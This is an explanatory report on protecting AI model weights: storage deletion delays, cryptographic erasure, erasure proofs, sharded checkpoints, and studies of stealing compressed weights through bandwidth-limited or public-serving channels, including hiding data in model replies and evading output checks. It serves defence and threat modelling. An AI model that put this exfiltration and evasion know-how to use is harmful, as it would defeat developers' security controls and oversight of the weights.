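These delays can follow one another. If a bucket on Google's service uses versioning, a deleted file first becomes an old version, and the recovery window begins when a clean-up rule deletes that version. With a 30-day rule, the data would last 37 days after the original deletion under the default window, or 120 days under the longest one.

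| Setting | Effect of an ordinary delete | What it takes to remove the data |
|---|---|---|
| AWS versioning | Adds a delete marker | Deleting every version by its identifier, or a rule that removes old versions |
| AWS Object Lock | Adds a delete marker and returns a success message | Waiting until the lock and any legal hold end, then deleting the version |
| AWS replication to another bucket | By default, adds a marker in the original bucket only | A separate deletion in each bucket |
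| Google soft delete | Starts the recovery window | Waiting 7 to 90 days |

Without these features, an engineer's mistake or an attacker's sabotage could destroy months of training, and Anthropic needs such protection for any weights it has promised to preserve. Problems arise when a company applies the same settings to everything. It can instead keep its few permanent models in a locked bucket and its recovery checkpoints in another with a short retention window or none, which is close to what Google recommends.

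### Replicas, backups and local drives

Many companies have their storage service copy each new file to a bucket in another region in case they lose the original. According to AWS's *Replicating delete markers between buckets*, deleting a file adds a delete marker only in the original bucket by default, which protects the replicas from accidental or malicious deletion. A customer can choose to copy the markers too, but a marker hides the replica without erasing it.

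Deleting a specific version from the original bucket permanently removes it there but does not delete the replica, according to *Why do we need S3 bucket versioning enabled*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer site. Automatic deletions also affect only the bucket where they run. AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* advises customers who want the same clean-up rules in both buckets to set them up in both. So a team whose clean-up rule permanently removes all old versions from its main bucket can still have a full set of checkpoints in another region.

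Backups raise the same problem, and different people often administer them. Google suggests backing up critical data to buckets in a separate project, because deleting a whole project makes its files unrecoverable. This is sensible advice against sabotage, but the backup project has its own list of people with access, so the backup can be stolen separately from the original. Anyone deleting a checkpoint has to know about the backup to delete it too.

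The drives inside the training machines are harder to check. Most are flash drives, which normally write new data to fresh blocks and leave the old contents in place until the drive's controller erases them. The operating system can't access those blocks, so a folder may look empty while the drive still holds parts of a shard.

*Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory* (2020) concludes that a proper check must search these hidden blocks as well as the visible ones, and that the drive's temporary memory must be cleared afterwards. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) considers reading every physical block the most reliable check but rejects it as far too slow and expensive. That study concerns small connected devices, and a data centre could spend more time on each drive. Still, only the drive's controller can reach all the blocks, so the company would depend on the manufacturer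 to provide the check.

### Destroying the key instead of the file

Encryption can avoid most of these problems. If a company encrypts a checkpoint before storing it, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including replicas, old versions and leftover fragments on a flash drive. The US standards agency NIST covers this method, called cryptographic erasure, in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88; Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which was revised in September 2025 for the first time since 2014. The July draft of the revision defined sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so unreadable data count as sanitized even if they remain on the disk.

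To erase checkpoints one at a time, the company needs a different key for each. Write Wᵢ for the contents of checkpoint i and Kᵢ for a random key of 256 bits. The company stores only the encrypted version:

Cᵢ = Encrypt(Kᵢ, Wᵢ)

The company can copy the encrypted checkpoint Cᵢ anywhere, but it keeps the key Kᵢ in a separate, closely guarded store. When it no longer needs the checkpoint, it destroys Kᵢ. Anyone with Cᵢ would then have to guess the key from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. Trying a billion billion keys per second for ten billion years would cover less than one part in 10⁴¹ of them.

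Storing a separate 256-bit key for each of the 20,200 checkpoints in Epoch's estimate for Llama 3 405B would take less than 650 kilobytes, since each key is 32 bytes. Guarding the keys and destroying the right ones on time is harder.

Cryptographic erasure can protect a checkpoint that has already been stolen, which ordinary deletion can't. If a thief took the encrypted file but not the key, destroying the key prevents the thief from getting it later. It also gives Häggström some of what he asked for, because in an emergency a company could destroy one small key instead of searching several regions for files. The company would still have to clear the weights from every machine running the model.

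A company can't delete a checkpoint by destroying its encryption key if the same key protects weights it must keep. For example, if one key protects a bucket holding 200 unneeded checkpoints and a final model that the company has promised to preserve, destroying the key would destroy the model too. Destroying one key also isn't enough if the storage service encrypts the copy in each region with a different key, because the other copies stay readable. Encrypting the checkpoint before it leaves the training cluster avoids this second problem, because all the copies then depend on the same key.

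Destroying a checkpoint's encryption key doesn't erase the checkpoint if a backup of the key survives. A sensible company keeps such backups, since losing the key by accident would destroy the data as thoroughly as losing the files. NIST says the 2025 revision added guidance on erasing keys, following an international standard for cryptographic equipment, and on when it may be acceptable to rely on keys that somebody else manages. A cloud provider may manage the key to a checkpoint it stores, in which case the developer has to trust the provider to destroy every copy.

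Permanent models and disposable checkpoints are poorly suited to sharing a key store. To fulfill its promise, Anthropic needs keys that will survive for decades, with several backups, while the key to a recovery checkpoint has to disappear completely within days. Keeping the two kinds of key in separate stores with separate backup rules would prevent the long-lived backups from preserving keys meant for destruction.

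The most serious gap in cryptographic erasure is that software has to decrypt the weights to use them. Destroying a key has no effect on the weights in a GPU's memory, an evaluation team's unencrypted export or a 4-bit version made earlier. A thief who read the checkpoint through a stolen account would probably have received it already decrypted, because storage services commonly decrypt files for any account with permission to read them. Cryptographic erasure cleans up storage very well but does little about copies in use. A company that relies on it has to require every export to be encrypted too, with its own key and expiry date.

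### Proving that a machine is empty

Sometimes one organisation has to convince another that it has deleted a model, for example after a partner has finished adapting its software for launch. Showing an empty folder proves very little. Researchers have designed protocols that give stronger evidence, but these are usually meant for small devices that might contain malicious code.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) distinguishes memory attestation from secure memory erasure. In attestation, a computer called the verifier checks what is in a device's memory. SWATT, for example, makes the device compute a checksum over its memory in a random order, so that it will very probably reach any malicious code. In erasure, the verifier makes the device overwrite all of its memory, without needing to know what was there before.

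A proof of erasure can work like this:

1. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites whatever was there.
3. The verifier picks blocks at random and asks the device to return them.

Random data can't be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps some old data has to leave out an equal amount of the random data. If it leaves out a fraction f and the verifier asks for c blocks, the chance that it has all of them is about:

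(1 − f)ᶜ

A 4-bit copy of Llama 3 405B is 203 GB, so hiding one on a machine with 8 TB of storage would take up about 2.5% of the space. The machine would have about an 8% chance of passing a check of 100 blocks, but less than a one in a hundred billion chance of passing a check of 1,000. The verifier can make the test as strict as it likes by checking more blocks, with little extra effort.

Filling the memory is the most demanding part of the test, and it makes the test unusable on storage that is in use. Meta's 240 PB storage system for Llama 3 would have taken about 33 hours to fill at its sustained speed of 2 TB per second, and it could not have held anything else. The test suits a machine that is about to leave the cluster or return to a supplier. The verifier also has to know how much memory the machine has, including the spare blocks in its flash drives, because 203 GB of hidden memory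 could hold the whole model.

The device must not get outside help either. Otherwise it could send the random data to another machine, keep the weights, and fetch each block when the verifier asks for it. According to the 2019 paper, most protocols assume that this doesn't happen. The paper cites SPEED as the first protocol designed to resist attackers who interfere with the communication, and notes that nobody had yet proved any erasure protocol secure in the standard formal models. The verifier could disconnect a server from the network during the test, which would make outside help much harder.

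Disconnecting the network does not undo earlier copying. Suppose two identical servers held the same checkpoint, and last week somebody copied the weights from only one of them to a drive and took it home. Both servers then go through a perfect erasure test and end up full of the same random data. Because they are now in exactly the same state, no test on them can show which one the weights were copied from.

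The partner's proof would therefore show only that this machine no longer holds the weights. Evidence about whether other copies exist has to come from records made while the machine held the weights, such as logs of who read the checkpoint and how much data left the network. A developer that wants those records has to arrange for them before it hands over the weights.

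## PyTorch's sharded checkpoints: how shards are reassembled and what a part is worth

A large training run often saves each checkpoint as hundreds or thousands of shards, so an interrupted download or a single stolen drive could easily give a thief only part of the model. If access logs show that someone copied only some of the files, the developer has to work out what the thief can do with them.

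Engineers split checkpoints to save time, not to keep the weights secret. *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) explains that gathering the whole state of a large model into one file would slow training unacceptably.

### The index that fits the shards together

PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) documents the library's tool for saving and loading sharded models. Each process in the training run, normally one per GPU, writes the pieces of the model it holds to at least one file. One process then completes the save by writing a small index file named .metadata. For each matrix in the model, the index lists its name, its full dimensions, its number format and the position of each piece.

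Suppose two GPUs share a matrix with 4 rows and 6 columns, and each holds three columns. The index records a 4 × 6 matrix in two pieces, one starting at column 1 and the other at column 4. Training then resumes on three GPUs with two columns each. For each new GPU, the software compares the columns it needs with the columns in each piece and reads only the overlap. If a piece covers columns a to b and the GPU needs columns c to d, the overlap runs from:

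max(a, c) to min(b, d)

There is no overlap if the first number is larger than the second. The three GPUs therefore read:

| New GPU | Columns needed | From the first file | From the second file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Nothing |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | Nothing | 5 and 6 |

A single process that asks for all six columns gets the complete matrix by the same calculation.

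Training teams routinely need this feature. A cluster that has lost machines may have to restart on fewer GPUs, and teams often fine-tune a model on a smaller cluster than the one that trained it. Testing and serving need the weights in a different arrangement again. PyTorch's tool can also write checkpoints as safetensors files, the Hugging Face format that many serving programs load, and its documentation has a short example that converts the weights to 16-bit numbers during the save. Ordinary, well-documented software can therefore turn a folder of shards into the compact copy that a thief would most want.

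If a save fails before the last step, its shards have no index, so PyTorch's normal loading function can't use them, but the weights in them are still readable.

After a theft, the defender can also use the index with the access log to identify which parts of the model the stolen files contain. A company that deletes a checkpoint after a suspected theft should therefore keep the index, and should guard it because it reveals the model's structure.

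### Universal Checkpointing

Some training software was much less flexible than PyTorch's tool. Lian and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, Microsoft and the company StasoSphere, found that most popular training frameworks could resume a sharded checkpoint only on the arrangement of GPUs that had saved it. On any other arrangement, loading failed because the names and shapes of the pieces didn't match. Converting directly from each of N arrangements to every other would take N × (N − 1) separate converters, or 90 for ten arrangements.

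Their solution, which they built into Microsoft's training library DeepSpeed, converts every checkpoint into one common format. Each named block of weights becomes three files, one for the weights and two for the optimizer's averages, and each file holds the complete block. How the software combines the pieces depends on how the GPUs had divided the block:

- If every GPU held an identical copy, it keeps one.
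- If each GPU held a strip, it joins the strips in order.
- If the GPUs had updated their copies independently, it averages them.
- If only one GPU held the block, it simply copies it.

It then strips out any filler the training software added to suit the hardware. A second step divides the blocks again for the new arrangement. Saving takes no longer than before, because the conversion happens only when a run resumes on a different arrangement.

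The team trained a model with 350 million weights on eight GPUs for 100 steps, then resumed it on ten other arrangements of one to four GPUs. They report that the training error stayed within 0.02 of the original run's, but their table shows gaps of up to 0.08 on an error of about 7.4. Some resumed runs had lower error than the original and others had higher, which fits the team's explanation that GPUs add numbers in a varying order and round them slightly differently. Converting and loading a checkpoint took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as loading an ordinary one. The method also worked on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, and Microsoft has used it to train its Phi-3 models.

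Resuming training from shards is harder than recovering the weights alone, because the optimizer state must be rearranged too. Lian and colleagues mention that existing tools could already convert the weights alone for evaluation, so a defender should treat a complete folder of shards as a complete model.

### Why a shard is not a secret share

Each shard contains ordinary numbers that anyone can read. Secret sharing, a cryptographic way of splitting data, does protect it. To see the difference, suppose the weights are a small matrix of single digits, with 7 and 2 in the top row and 4 and 9 in the bottom row.

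Ordinary sharding cuts the matrix in two and gives each GPU a row. Secret sharing starts by drawing a random digit r for each weight w. The first piece holds r, and the second holds:

(w − r) mod 10

This is the difference with 10 added if it is negative. To recover the weight, add the two digits and drop any tens.

| Method | Piece 1 | Piece 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sharding | 7 2 | 4 9 |
| Secret sharing | 3 9 (top), 8 5 (bottom) | 4 3 (top), 6 4 (bottom) |

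The first ordinary shard gives a thief half of the weights exactly, while the first secret share gives none of them. The 3 in the share's top left corner is consistent with every possible weight, since the other piece would have a 7 there if the true weight were 0, an 8 if it were 1, and so on. Because r was random, seeing the 3 doesn't make any weight more likely than it was before.

More general versions set a threshold, such as any three pieces out of five. Fewer pieces than the threshold reveal nothing, while enough pieces reveal everything. For a threshold of two, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Two points fix the line, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. (Practical schemes use a finite set of whole numbers so that every height is equally likely.)

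Secret sharing takes a lot of storage for model weights, because each share is as large as the original. Five shares of the 16-bit weights of Llama 3 405B would take 4.05 TB, compared with 810 GB in total for five ordinary shards. The GPUs would also have to combine the shares before they could run the model in the usual way. A company can protect a stored checkpoint with much less storage by encrypting it and splitting only the 32-byte key, since five shares of the key take up 160 bytes.

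Ordinary shards normally sit in one folder behind one set of credentials, so they count as a single exposure, however many files there are.

### What a stolen part contains

The value of an incomplete set of shards depends on how the training software divided the model. *DataStates-LLM* describes a common arrangement in which each group of GPUs holds a run of consecutive layers and each GPU in the group holds a slice of each of those layers. The GPUs in a group are usually in the same machine because they exchange so much data.

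In the 13-billion-weight test described earlier, 16 GPUs on four machines held a version of Llama 2, split into four groups of layers with each layer cut into four slices. If the software arranged the slices in the usual way, each machine held about ten complete, consecutive layers out of 40, and each GPU held a quarter of each of those layers. The checkpoint had 172 files of weights, which is consistent with one file for each quarter of each layer (160 files) plus 12 for the rest of the model.

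Neither kind of part would be much use on its own. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so a block of layers from the middle of a model has no meaningful input and can't produce text. A slice of every layer isn't enough to run even one layer as designed, because most of each matrix is missing.

A mixture-of-experts model may still work after losing some of its experts, the parallel blocks that hold most of its weights, because a small component called the router picks only a few experts for each token and the rest do nothing.

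Whether a shard contains whole experts depends on the software. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* lists expert parallelism, which normally puts different experts on different GPUs, among the methods its training library supports. But in an example from Lian and colleagues, two GPUs each hold half of every expert. A thief with one GPU's files would get some complete experts in the first case but only fragments in the second.

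### RAND's 25% and the pruning experiments

RAND wrote in 2024 that stealing even 25% of a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities, because so many models use a mixture-of-experts design. The report said it was "not clear" that around 1% would be useful or need protection. It warned that this assessment could change, and cited no experiment for either figure.

In its advice on how much data to let researchers take out of a secure system, RAND recommends assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look. This is sensible, since a quarter of a model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up one sixteenth of the space of the whole model at 16 bits.

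Engineers have since run experiments close to RAND's 25% for a different purpose. They remove experts from models to make them cheaper to run, which they call pruning. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which experts to keep. These are the scores from one of its tests:

| Experts kept per layer | Random choice | Most frequently used experts | One of the paper's own methods |
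|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 80.5 |
| 48 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 93.7 |
| 64 | 27.1 | 74.9 | 96.2 |

The paper tests GLM-4.5-Air, which has 128 experts per layer, so 32 experts would be a quarter of the total. On a coding test, the model scored 0.5%, 3.5% and 22.4% as the number of randomly chosen experts rose.

RAND was probably right that a quarter of the experts can be valuable, but only if they are the right ones. The better pruning methods run the complete model on sample text to estimate how much each expert matters. Someone who steals only the files on one server can't do that, and would most likely end up with something like a random selection of experts. An insider who can run the whole model but can take out only a little data is in a much stronger position. RAND was writing about limits on insiders like this, and 25% is a prudent figure for setting them, but it probably overstates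 the damage from an accidental leak of a few shards.

Other pruning studies also found that a large part of a model can be redundant and that the choice of experts matters a great deal:

- In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models performed as well as before with about half of their experts removed. Performance fell more sharply after that.
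- *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) reports a benchmark on which one method still scored 91.9 after removing 40% of the experts. Keeping the most frequently used experts scored only 26.0 after removing 20%, and 2.0 after removing half.
- *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) removed two of the eight experts in each layer of Mistral's Mixtral. One method kept 98% of the original accuracy, while the paper's own method kept 63%.

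A thief might need noticeably more than 25% of the weights to get a working quarter of the experts. The experts also need the router and other shared parts, which a thief with only a few expert files wouldn't have. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), models that kept half of their expert capacity still needed 61% of the original memory on average. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, though, treats the share of experts and the share of weights as about equal because experts make up most of the weights.

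None of these benchmarks measures dangerous capability, and pruning doesn't weaken every ability equally. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* found that removing half of the experts preserved the ability to generate text at the expense of answering questions. Qwen3 kept 86% of its question-answering performance and GLM-4.7-Flash kept 67%. Trimming individual neurons inside the experts instead kept more than 90% on both. A damaged model with a poor average score could therefore still be good at something harmful.

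The neuron result also means that keeping the right half of the neurons in every expert can work as well as keeping half of the experts whole. A GPU's slice of an expert contains whichever neurons the software happened to put there, so it would probably do much worse.

None of the experiments tested a fraction close to RAND's 1%. RAND's doubt about the value of 1% seems reasonable, though this is an extrapolation. Scores dropped steeply when the share of experts kept went from half to a quarter, even with careful selection. In a model with 128 experts per layer, 1% is about one expert per layer, and such models normally use several for each token. One per cent of a trillion-weight model is ten billion weights, enough for a useful small model, but these weights were trained to work with the missing ones rather than on their own.

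### Training replacements for the missing parts

A thief could also try to train replacements for the missing parts. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) tested this on three small image-recognition networks. The team kept the early layers they had recovered, reset the rest and retrained the network. The more layers they kept, the less training data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. Part of a model can therefore save a thief some of the cost of training, even if it doesn't work by itself.

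These networks are a weak guide to frontier language models, which are many thousands of times larger. Someone with ten of a model's 40 layers would still have to train the other 30, which might take computing power on the scale of the original run. They could instead download a complete open model for free. Rebuilding a stolen fragment would make sense only if the result were much better than that open model, and few thieves who could afford the training would need the fragment, though a state might be an exception.

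The missing parts matter less if the thief already controls a machine that runs the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies an attacker in this position who must send the weights out slowly to avoid detection. It assumes, without testing, that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This is probably true for a model without experts, but the pruning results suggest that a carefully chosen half of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model could be worth almost as much as all of them.

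## Weight theft under a bandwidth limit: the compression study of January 2026

An intruder who controls a machine that runs the model still has to get the weights out of the data centre. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, however the intruder got in. If the system can send out at most B bytes a day and the smallest copy worth stealing is S bytes, the theft takes at least S/B days. The company chooses B but has much less control over S, because a thief can compress the weights before sending them.

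### RAND's proposed limits

In 2024, RAND proposed egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a secure system, for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. Reviewing such code is difficult because people can misuse harmless-looking functions. RAND's example is a function that returns a single weight, which somebody could call repeatedly until they had all of them. A limit works even if nobody understands the code. Researchers may send in any amount of code and data, but the total that comes out must stay below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year.

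RAND also gave more concrete examples. A server might send out at most 400 KB an hour, or each approved researcher might get 1 GB a month, with up to 50 accounts. RAND justified the tight limits by noting that people can't read more than about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB an hour is about 889 bits (111 bytes) per second. It may have mixed up bits and bytes. More seriously, 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60% of a 1 TB model.

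Besides the tenfold safety margin described earlier, RAND advised companies to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight. It is unclear whether the tenfold reduction includes the saving from 4-bit storage or comes on top of it. For Llama 3 405B, the minimum times are:

| Assumed size of the stolen copy | One server at 400 KB an hour | 50 accounts at 1 GB a month each |
|---|---|---|
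| 810 GB (16-bit weights) | 231 years | 16 months |
| 203 GB (4-bit weights) | 58 years | 4 months |
| 81 GB (a tenth of the 16-bit size) | 23 years | 7 weeks |
| 20 GB (a tenth of the 4-bit size) | 6 years | 12 days |

Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who took over the software that counts the quotas wouldn't need their help. At its fourth security level, RAND therefore calls for limits built into the hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, on every connection to the outside. It gives the example of letting out at most 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the 16-bit weights of Llama 3 405B, that is about 10 kilobits per second, roughly a fifth as fast as a dial-up modem.

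### How small a stolen copy can be

RAND's margin was a guess about future compression. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Georgia Tech and the Center for AI Safety, tested how far compression can go. A thief can make the file much smaller than ordinary quantization does, because ordinary quantization has to produce a model that runs quickly as it is, while a stolen file can be unusable until someone unpacks and retrains it.

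The team compressed two open models from the Qwen2 family, retrained them briefly and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing scores about 25%. For comparison, they tested AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that still have to run efficiently.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Score with the study's method | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
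| Qwen2-1.5B (original score 56.5) | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (original score 70.5) | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model had the best result, losing only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The retraining used a billion tokens, around 0.01% of the number used in the model's original training. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

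The exam score understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the same compressed model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original. The larger model did worse, losing 22 points on the exam at 1.52 bits. At 3 bits the new method was no better than AQLM. The team retrained this model on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more retraining. A thief with a valuable model could afford far more retraining.

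The team claims in the abstract to compress models up to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", and suggests that Llama 3 70B might be compressed 160 times, to 0.1 bits per weight. The evidence for the 160-fold figure is weak, because they measured how much the compressed weights differed from the originals but did not run the compressed model to see whether it still worked. The 14-fold result is more reliable, but it comes from a model hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model.

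At 1.15 bits per weight, Llama 3 405B would take up 58 GB. RAND's advice covers this size if the tenfold margin comes on top of 4-bit storage, which gives 20 GB, but not if the margin includes it, which gives 81 GB, so a company should use the stricter 20 GB reading. At 0.1 bits per weight, the model would take up 5 GB, and even the stricter reading would not cover that.

### Theft through a public service

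The study also estimates how long a theft would take from a company that serves a model to the public. It assumes that an intruder has already broken into a serving machine and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't carry anything out by hand. The company inspects all outgoing traffic, so the intruder hides data inside normal-looking replies to accounts they control. The time in days is:

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

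Here M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of a reply that can hold hidden data. If the company has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

The team based its estimates on GPT-4, assuming 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, or 3.6 TB. It allowed the thief up to 200,000 accounts out of 100 million users, and hidden data up to a tenth of each reply. The compressed copy is 32 times smaller, about half a bit per weight, which is slightly beyond the level at which Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points. With the thief at those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

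| What each user receives per day | Full 16-bit model | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Compression matters most for the text-only service, where it raises the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.2% to 83% if the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, as the study assumes. The kind of service matters even more, since sending each user one image a day multiplies the traffic by 51. The study therefore suggests keeping the systems that produce images and sound separate from the language model's machines, which would then need only enough bandwidth for text.

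The 0.1% daily chance of detection is an assumption, and the text-only result depends heavily on it. If the company had a 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief's chance of finishing in six months would fall from 83% to 15%. When the daily chance of detection p is small, the thief's chance of success over T days is close to e^(−pT), so doubling p protects the company as much as halving the egress limit, which doubles T.

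The estimates probably make theft look somewhat easier than it is. The team acknowledges that its estimates leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the company's own machines, which the company might notice, and the chance that a more active thief is easier to catch.

### Making honest replies smaller

A public service can't operate under anything like RAND's limits. In the study's text-only case, 100 million users receive 3 TB a day. A yearly cap of 5% of a 3.6 TB model's size would allow 180 GB, which those users would use up in under an hour and a half. The company can lower the cap only by sending its users less data. The study credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with suggesting in 2024 that companies combine upload limits with compression of the model's replies.

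In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (April 2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. A language model can predict the next word of a text well, so a compression program that uses its predictions needs very few bits for a likely word. The receiver needs the same predictor, which can be a smaller, less valuable model. Ordinary file compression reduces most text to about a third of its size, and earlier programs based on language models reduced Wikipedia articles to about a tenth. The team got down to about 3% by first asking the model to rewrite its reply more concisely, which would cut the 3 TB a day to roughly 90 GB.

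Compressing replies to 3% of their original size cuts traffic 33-fold, but it slows a thief who hides data in the text by much less. The compression study assumes that such a thief can hide about 5 bits in each word of ordinary text. A compressed reply has only about 1.4 bits per original word, so a thief who used every one of those bits would need at least three times as long, which is still a useful delay.

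The study's most extreme method sends ten bits per reply. A small model drafts an answer, asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises the draft. On the easier tests, the method fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had got right. On harder tests it fixed 7% to 38%. Much of the gain seems to come from the extra thinking rather than the large model's knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the small model fixed 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% with the large model's help. On 34 competition problems from AIME, it did better without the large model's help.

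Most customers who pay for a frontier model wouldn't accept only ten bits of help from it. The team proposes trying the ten-bit method first and sending a fuller reply when the result isn't good enough. How low a company could then set its bandwidth limit depends on how often the fuller reply is needed and how much computation the extra steps take.

RAND's fourth level lets a company draw the boundary around a single machine. Suppose that machine runs Llama 3 405B and writes 1,000 tokens a second, an invented rate. At about four characters per token, it would send 126 GB of plain text a year, or 16% of the size of the model's 16-bit weights. Concise rewriting and compression would reduce that to under 4 GB, or 0.5%, well within RAND's 5% limit. But an intruder who controls 10,000 machines could send a different part of the model from each, and each would have to leak only 20 MB of the 4-bit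 weights. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total across machines.

### Checking the replies

A company can also check its model's replies for hidden data. Language models choose words partly at random, but the software derives the random choices from a starting number, called a seed. A second machine with the same weights and seed can repeat the calculation and should produce almost exactly the same reply. Hidden data would show up as words the model would not have chosen. Small rounding differences between runs still let the thief hide some data.

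Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested this on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. With the check in place, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the largest model's replies. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1%, but a later passage gives 0.01%. The difference matters to a service that sends billions of replies, because someone has to decide how to handle each alarm.

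This defence adds another copy of the weights, because the checking machine needs its own. The team proposes running the checks on separate, isolated hardware. That hardware can be slower and simpler than the serving machines and never has to communicate with customers, so it should be easier to protect.

### Marking the weights

The compression study tested three defences that change the weights themselves. Retraining a model to make it harder to compress increased the difficulty by only 3% to 10%, which is negligible next to 14-fold compression. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The team found that a thief could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer, though recovering a whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the method isn't enough by itself.

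The most promising defence was a forensic watermark, a 128-bit message that can record when and where the model's owner made the copy. The team encodes the message by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer, with some redundancy so that the owner can still read it if some of the bits are damaged. Adding the mark takes about a tenth of a second on one GPU. After the team fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong and they could still recover the whole message. Mistral said its leaked model also carried a watermark, but hasn't explained what that mark recorded.

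If each server's copy has its own mark, a company can tell which server a stolen file came from. No erasure test can show this. The company could mark every checkpoint copy it exports for testing or sends to a partner, since these are the hardest to supervise.

The team didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and it reports no test of whether the mark survives the extreme compression described in the same paper. A thief who followed the paper's scenario would compress the weights and then retrain them, which might well destroy changes this small. The owner also has to get hold of the stolen weights to read the mark. That could happen if a criminal posted the file online, but not if an intelligence service kept the model to itself.

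### Why checkpoint storage has to be inside the limit

A training run regularly sends complete copies of the weights to storage, so the connection between the training machines and the storage system can't have a low bandwidth limit. Under RAND's limit of 400 KB an hour, a single 4.86 TB checkpoint of Llama 3 405B would take almost 1,400 years to upload. If a run uploaded one of these checkpoints every hour, an illustrative rate, it would send about 117 TB a day. A stolen 4-bit copy of 203 GB would add 0.17% to that day's traffic, and the 58 GB version would add 0.05%. Normal variation in traffic would hide either one.

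The company can avoid the conflict by keeping checkpoint storage inside the bandwidth-limited boundary, along with the machines that test, fine-tune and run the model. Checkpoints can then move at full speed inside the boundary, and the cap applies only to the small amount of data that has to cross it. At 400 KB an hour, a run could send out 100,000 four-byte numbers every hour, enough for detailed charts of its progress.

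The limit makes faults harder to diagnose. If a crash made each of 16,384 GPUs write a 1 KB error message, sending all the messages out would take 41 hours. Engineers, and any of the storage supplier's staff helping with the fault, would have to read them on machines inside the boundary. Every such arrangement puts more people and equipment inside, where the limit gives no protection. An intruder there can copy weights between machines at full speed and still has only one boundary to cross.

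Off-site backups need an exception, because one complete 16-bit copy would use up a hundred years of a 1% annual allowance. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. This works for an occasional backup or a new data centre but not for hourly uploads. Alternatively, a company could connect two sites by a private link and treat them as one system, with a single limit on all data leaving the combined system. The link has to lead only to the approved storage, even if the checkpoints are encrypted, because traffic monitors can't distinguish an encrypted checkpoint from weights that a thief has encrypted.

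### The dispute over limits, and Anthropic's attempt

RAND reported a "heated debate" over rate limits among the experts it interviewed. Some considered the limits extremely useful and thought a company could adopt them without much effect on legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A low limit seems practical for a research system that returns charts and test scores, but close to impossible for a service that streams video to millions of people. Public text services fall in between. The work on shorter and verified replies strengthens the case for limiting them, but it hasn't included a test against a real intruder.

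Anthropic, for example, announced on 22 May 2025 that it limits the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its model weights (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The limits were among the protections it introduced for Claude Opus 4 under a standard called AI Safety Level 3. In its report on the standard, Anthropic described these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more experimental than its other new measures, most of which followed established practice. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its system would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed.

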